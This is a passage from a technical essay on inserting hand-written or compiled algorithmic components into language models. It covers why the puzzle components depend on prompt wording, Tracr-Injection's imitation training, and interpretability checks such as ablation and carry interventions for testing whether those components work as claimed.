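| Tracking 7 objects | 14.3 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
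| Liar puzzles | 50.0 | 100.0 | 53.6 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| Navigation | 50.0 | 92.3 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 78.3 |
| True-or-false expressions | 50.0 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The components' column shows averages over finished sessions. LoRA had barely learned the tasks with five and seven objects, so its scores on them are weak evidence about wording.

Navigation is the exception among the written components. The combined Gemma model solved every navigation puzzle in the familiar wording but only 78.3% of the reworded ones, hardly better than LoRA. On the reworded puzzles, it was still perfect when the walker always faces forward, but it scored 57.7%, not far above guessing, when the walker turns. The component can evidently track turns, because it does so in the familiar wording. The fault is therefore most likely in the part that detects a turn in the text. A tester could check this by writing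 the correct heading into the component's activations after each turn. If the answers were then correct, the rest of the algorithm would be intact.

Even the reworded puzzles probably kept part of the original prompt. The puzzle components' gates open in response to a fixed system message and worked examples, which the evaluation includes with every item. Someone who typed one of these puzzles into an ordinary chat would probably get the original model's answer.

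### A component that the host does not use

In LM², the story-writing circuit and the chat model share a file but hardly interact. The chat model's own layers contribute nothing while the circuit writes a story, so Chawla and Dhiman can offer a faster mode that skips those layers. It produces the same text at 85 to 90 characters per second on one graphics processor.

The chat model decides whether to start the generator and writes the first sentence of the story. After that, the generator loses track of characters and objects within a few sentences, and the chat model cannot use what it has learned about stories to correct the text. Chawla and Dhiman point out that a separate small model could also run on the same computer, would be easier to update and might need fewer resources. They did not compare the two arrangements.

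An addition component may help its host only modestly, even though many problems contain sums. On the word problems of GSM-HARD, even a perfect calculator for sums and differences raised Qwen's score only from 23.5% to 28.25%. Rivadeneira Quintero measured 32.0% with a calculator for all four operations.

More than two-thirds of the answers were wrong even when the arithmetic was perfect. These errors must have other causes, such as choosing the wrong operation or misreading the problem. The written component would probably not have helped at all, because its gates don't open for a sum that comes up halfway through the model's reasoning.

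### Whether the model or an attached program has the ability

Arguably, somebody has attached a program to the model in these cases, and the model itself has not learned to add or to write stories. Rivadeneira Quintero's own division of labour supports this, since the host supplies the tokens, embeddings and position codes, and the agent supplies the algorithm. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) raise a similar objection to an earlier system by Weng and colleagues, in which hand-written rules determine when a compiled module takes over from the language model. They question what advantage this has over running ordinary code outside the model.

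The other view is that the location of the computation is what counts. A written component runs in the host's forward pass, reads the host's activations, and has its trigger in the weights rather than in a separate program (as in LM²). Trained models have specialised parts too. GPT-2 is still credited with identifying indirect objects, even though only 26 of its heads do most of the computation. If an engineer had written those same heads, the model would behave identically.

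This is a good argument about the modified model as a whole, which can add 30-digit numbers when asked in the right form. But people usually expect an ability to extend beyond one form of question. Someone who can add can also use addition to work out a bill. A reasonable test of an ability is therefore whether the rest of the model can use the component's result in a task the component wasn't written for. The addition components fail this test, and Rivadeneira Quintero describes his puzzle components similarly, as computation for a fixed task format.

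If training continues after a component is inserted, the network can start using it for a task it wasn't built for. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition model into a larger network and then trained the network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one of the resulting models, 42 of the 48 inserted nodes (each usually an attention head or MLP at one token position) took part in addition. Forty also took part in subtractions with a positive answer, and 29 in subtractions with a negative answer.

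It did so by changing the circuit. Many nodes that had only added digits now subtracted them as well. When the researchers restored the inserted weights every 100 training steps, the network became less accurate. This suggests that a host may need to alter a component to make full use of it. The original program then no longer fully describes what the component does.

### Training a model to imitate a program

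Vergara-Browne and Soto try to get a known algorithm into a model without attaching anything. They write a program in RASP, compile it with Tracr, and train GPT-2 large to imitate the compiled network's internal activations as well as its answers. The training loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

L_CE penalises wrong answers on the task. L_KL penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. L_ALG compares the two networks layer by layer. If h_i is GPT-2's activation after layer i, W a learned linear map and c_i the compiled network's activation after the same layer, then L_ALG is the average of

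1 − cos(W h_i, c_i)

over the compiled network's layers. It is zero when the mapped activations point in the same directions as the compiled ones.

A model could satisfy this loss and still get its answers another way. To make that harder during training, the researchers modify the activation after the last matched layer. They keep the part that W reads and replace the rest with activations from another example, so only the part that W reads still carries dependable information about the current problem.

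The method works on problems like those in training. It raised accuracy on sums of up to three digits from 0.1% to 95.0%, with almost no change in how well the model predicts unrelated text. Ordinary fine-tuning, without L_ALG and the replacement step, reached 99.7%. W also recovers the program's variables at each token, such as the number of opening brackets so far. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training explicitly rewarded W for producing those values.

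Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the model's activations to test whether it uses the variables. Noise in the directions that encode the program's answer did more damage than noise in the same number of random directions. They report this only for the bracket task and say it "suggests partially" a causal role. Since the noise targeted the answer, the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model computes the answer through the program's earlier steps. An interchange intervention on the bracket count would have tested that directly.

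Unfamiliar inputs give a clearer picture. The table shows accuracy in percent and whether the compiled program itself can solve each kind of problem:

| Test | Program solves it | Imitation | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with a carry through every column, such as 299 + 1 | yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Counting the x's in a text made only of x's | yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting the x's after replacing every y with z | yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
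| Matching brackets, with the last bracket missing | yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Matching brackets, three times as many as in training | no | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Matching brackets, with a new kind of bracket | no | 99.1 | 84.3 |

The counting program looks only for x, so its count is the same whether the other letters are y or z. The trained model's accuracy fell from 99.2% on the familiar version to 4.6% when those letters were changed, so it is not running the program on the new texts. The result on carries in addition also suggests that the imitating model is not running its program. Vergara-Browne and Soto had expected this model to have an advantage on carries, because they are the hard part of writing an adder in RASP, but it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

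On brackets, the imitating model did much better than the fine-tuned one, so the method sometimes changes what a model learns. But two of its three successes are on problems that the compiled program cannot handle. The model may have learned a more general form of bracket counting, which would be useful but would not be a copy of the program. The third success is also a little doubtful, because every sequence with its last bracket missing is unbalanced, so a model that tended to answer "no" would do well.

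Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model seems to stop representing the program's variables on inputs very different from its training data. L_ALG measures the match only on training examples, so the method doesn't guarantee one on other inputs. They suggest that future work should also distil the program's causal structure. That would mean training on runs with swapped internal values, much as Gupta and colleagues did for the InterpBench models.

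### A check for each failure

Each of these faults calls for a different check:

| Possible fault | Check | Result if the component works as claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is shorter than claimed | Adversarial cases built from the specification | Correct sums for every starting column and number of nines |
| The component depends on wording | New sentence patterns that its designer was not told about | About the same accuracy as before |
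| The host doesn't use the component | Removing the component | Lower scores on every task that supposedly uses it |
| The answers come from other steps | Changing an internal carry | A change of one in the digit that receives the carry, and no other change |
| The description is wrong in a way nobody thought to test | Reading the weights back | A program that matches the description |

A tester can easily remove a component that is separate from the host's weights by setting its output to zero. Accuracy on long sums should then fall from 100% to the original model's level. The same comparison on word problems would show whether the host uses the component there. This check isn't possible with Tracr-Injection, which fine-tunes the whole model and leaves no separate part to remove. Removal also can't show whether the component uses a carry circuit or a lookup table.

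Changing a carry can distinguish a component that adds by the intended mechanism from one that gets right answers another way. No carry enters the hundreds column in 361 + 234 = 595, but one does in 367 + 238 = 605. If a tester copies the value of that carry from the second run into the first, a component that works as described should answer 695. As a control, she can copy the value from 362 + 235, which also has no carry into the hundreds column, and the answer should stay at 595.

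A tester has to change every copy of the carry at once. In a model that both adds and subtracts, Quirke and colleagues found several heads that deliver the same borrow, the subtraction equivalent of a carry. Changing all of these heads together changed the answer digit every time, while the matched controls never changed it. Changing any one head had almost no effect, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence against the explanation. A component that computes the carry from only five columns would also pass this check on short sums, so the check cannot replace the adversarial cases.

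Of the five checks, only reading the weights back could find the carry limit if nobody already suspected it. The columns that the added heads read determine the width of the window, so someone who worked out what each head does could count those columns before running any sums. Rivadeneira Quintero leaves this to future work. He proposes comparing the recovered circuits with the manual and the agent's reports, and notes that every component comes with the code that wrote it, which should help. But the code mainly records what the agent meant to build, so the comparison has to start from the finished weights. That may be manageable for the addition component with 330 neurons, but one of the multiplication components has 20,870.
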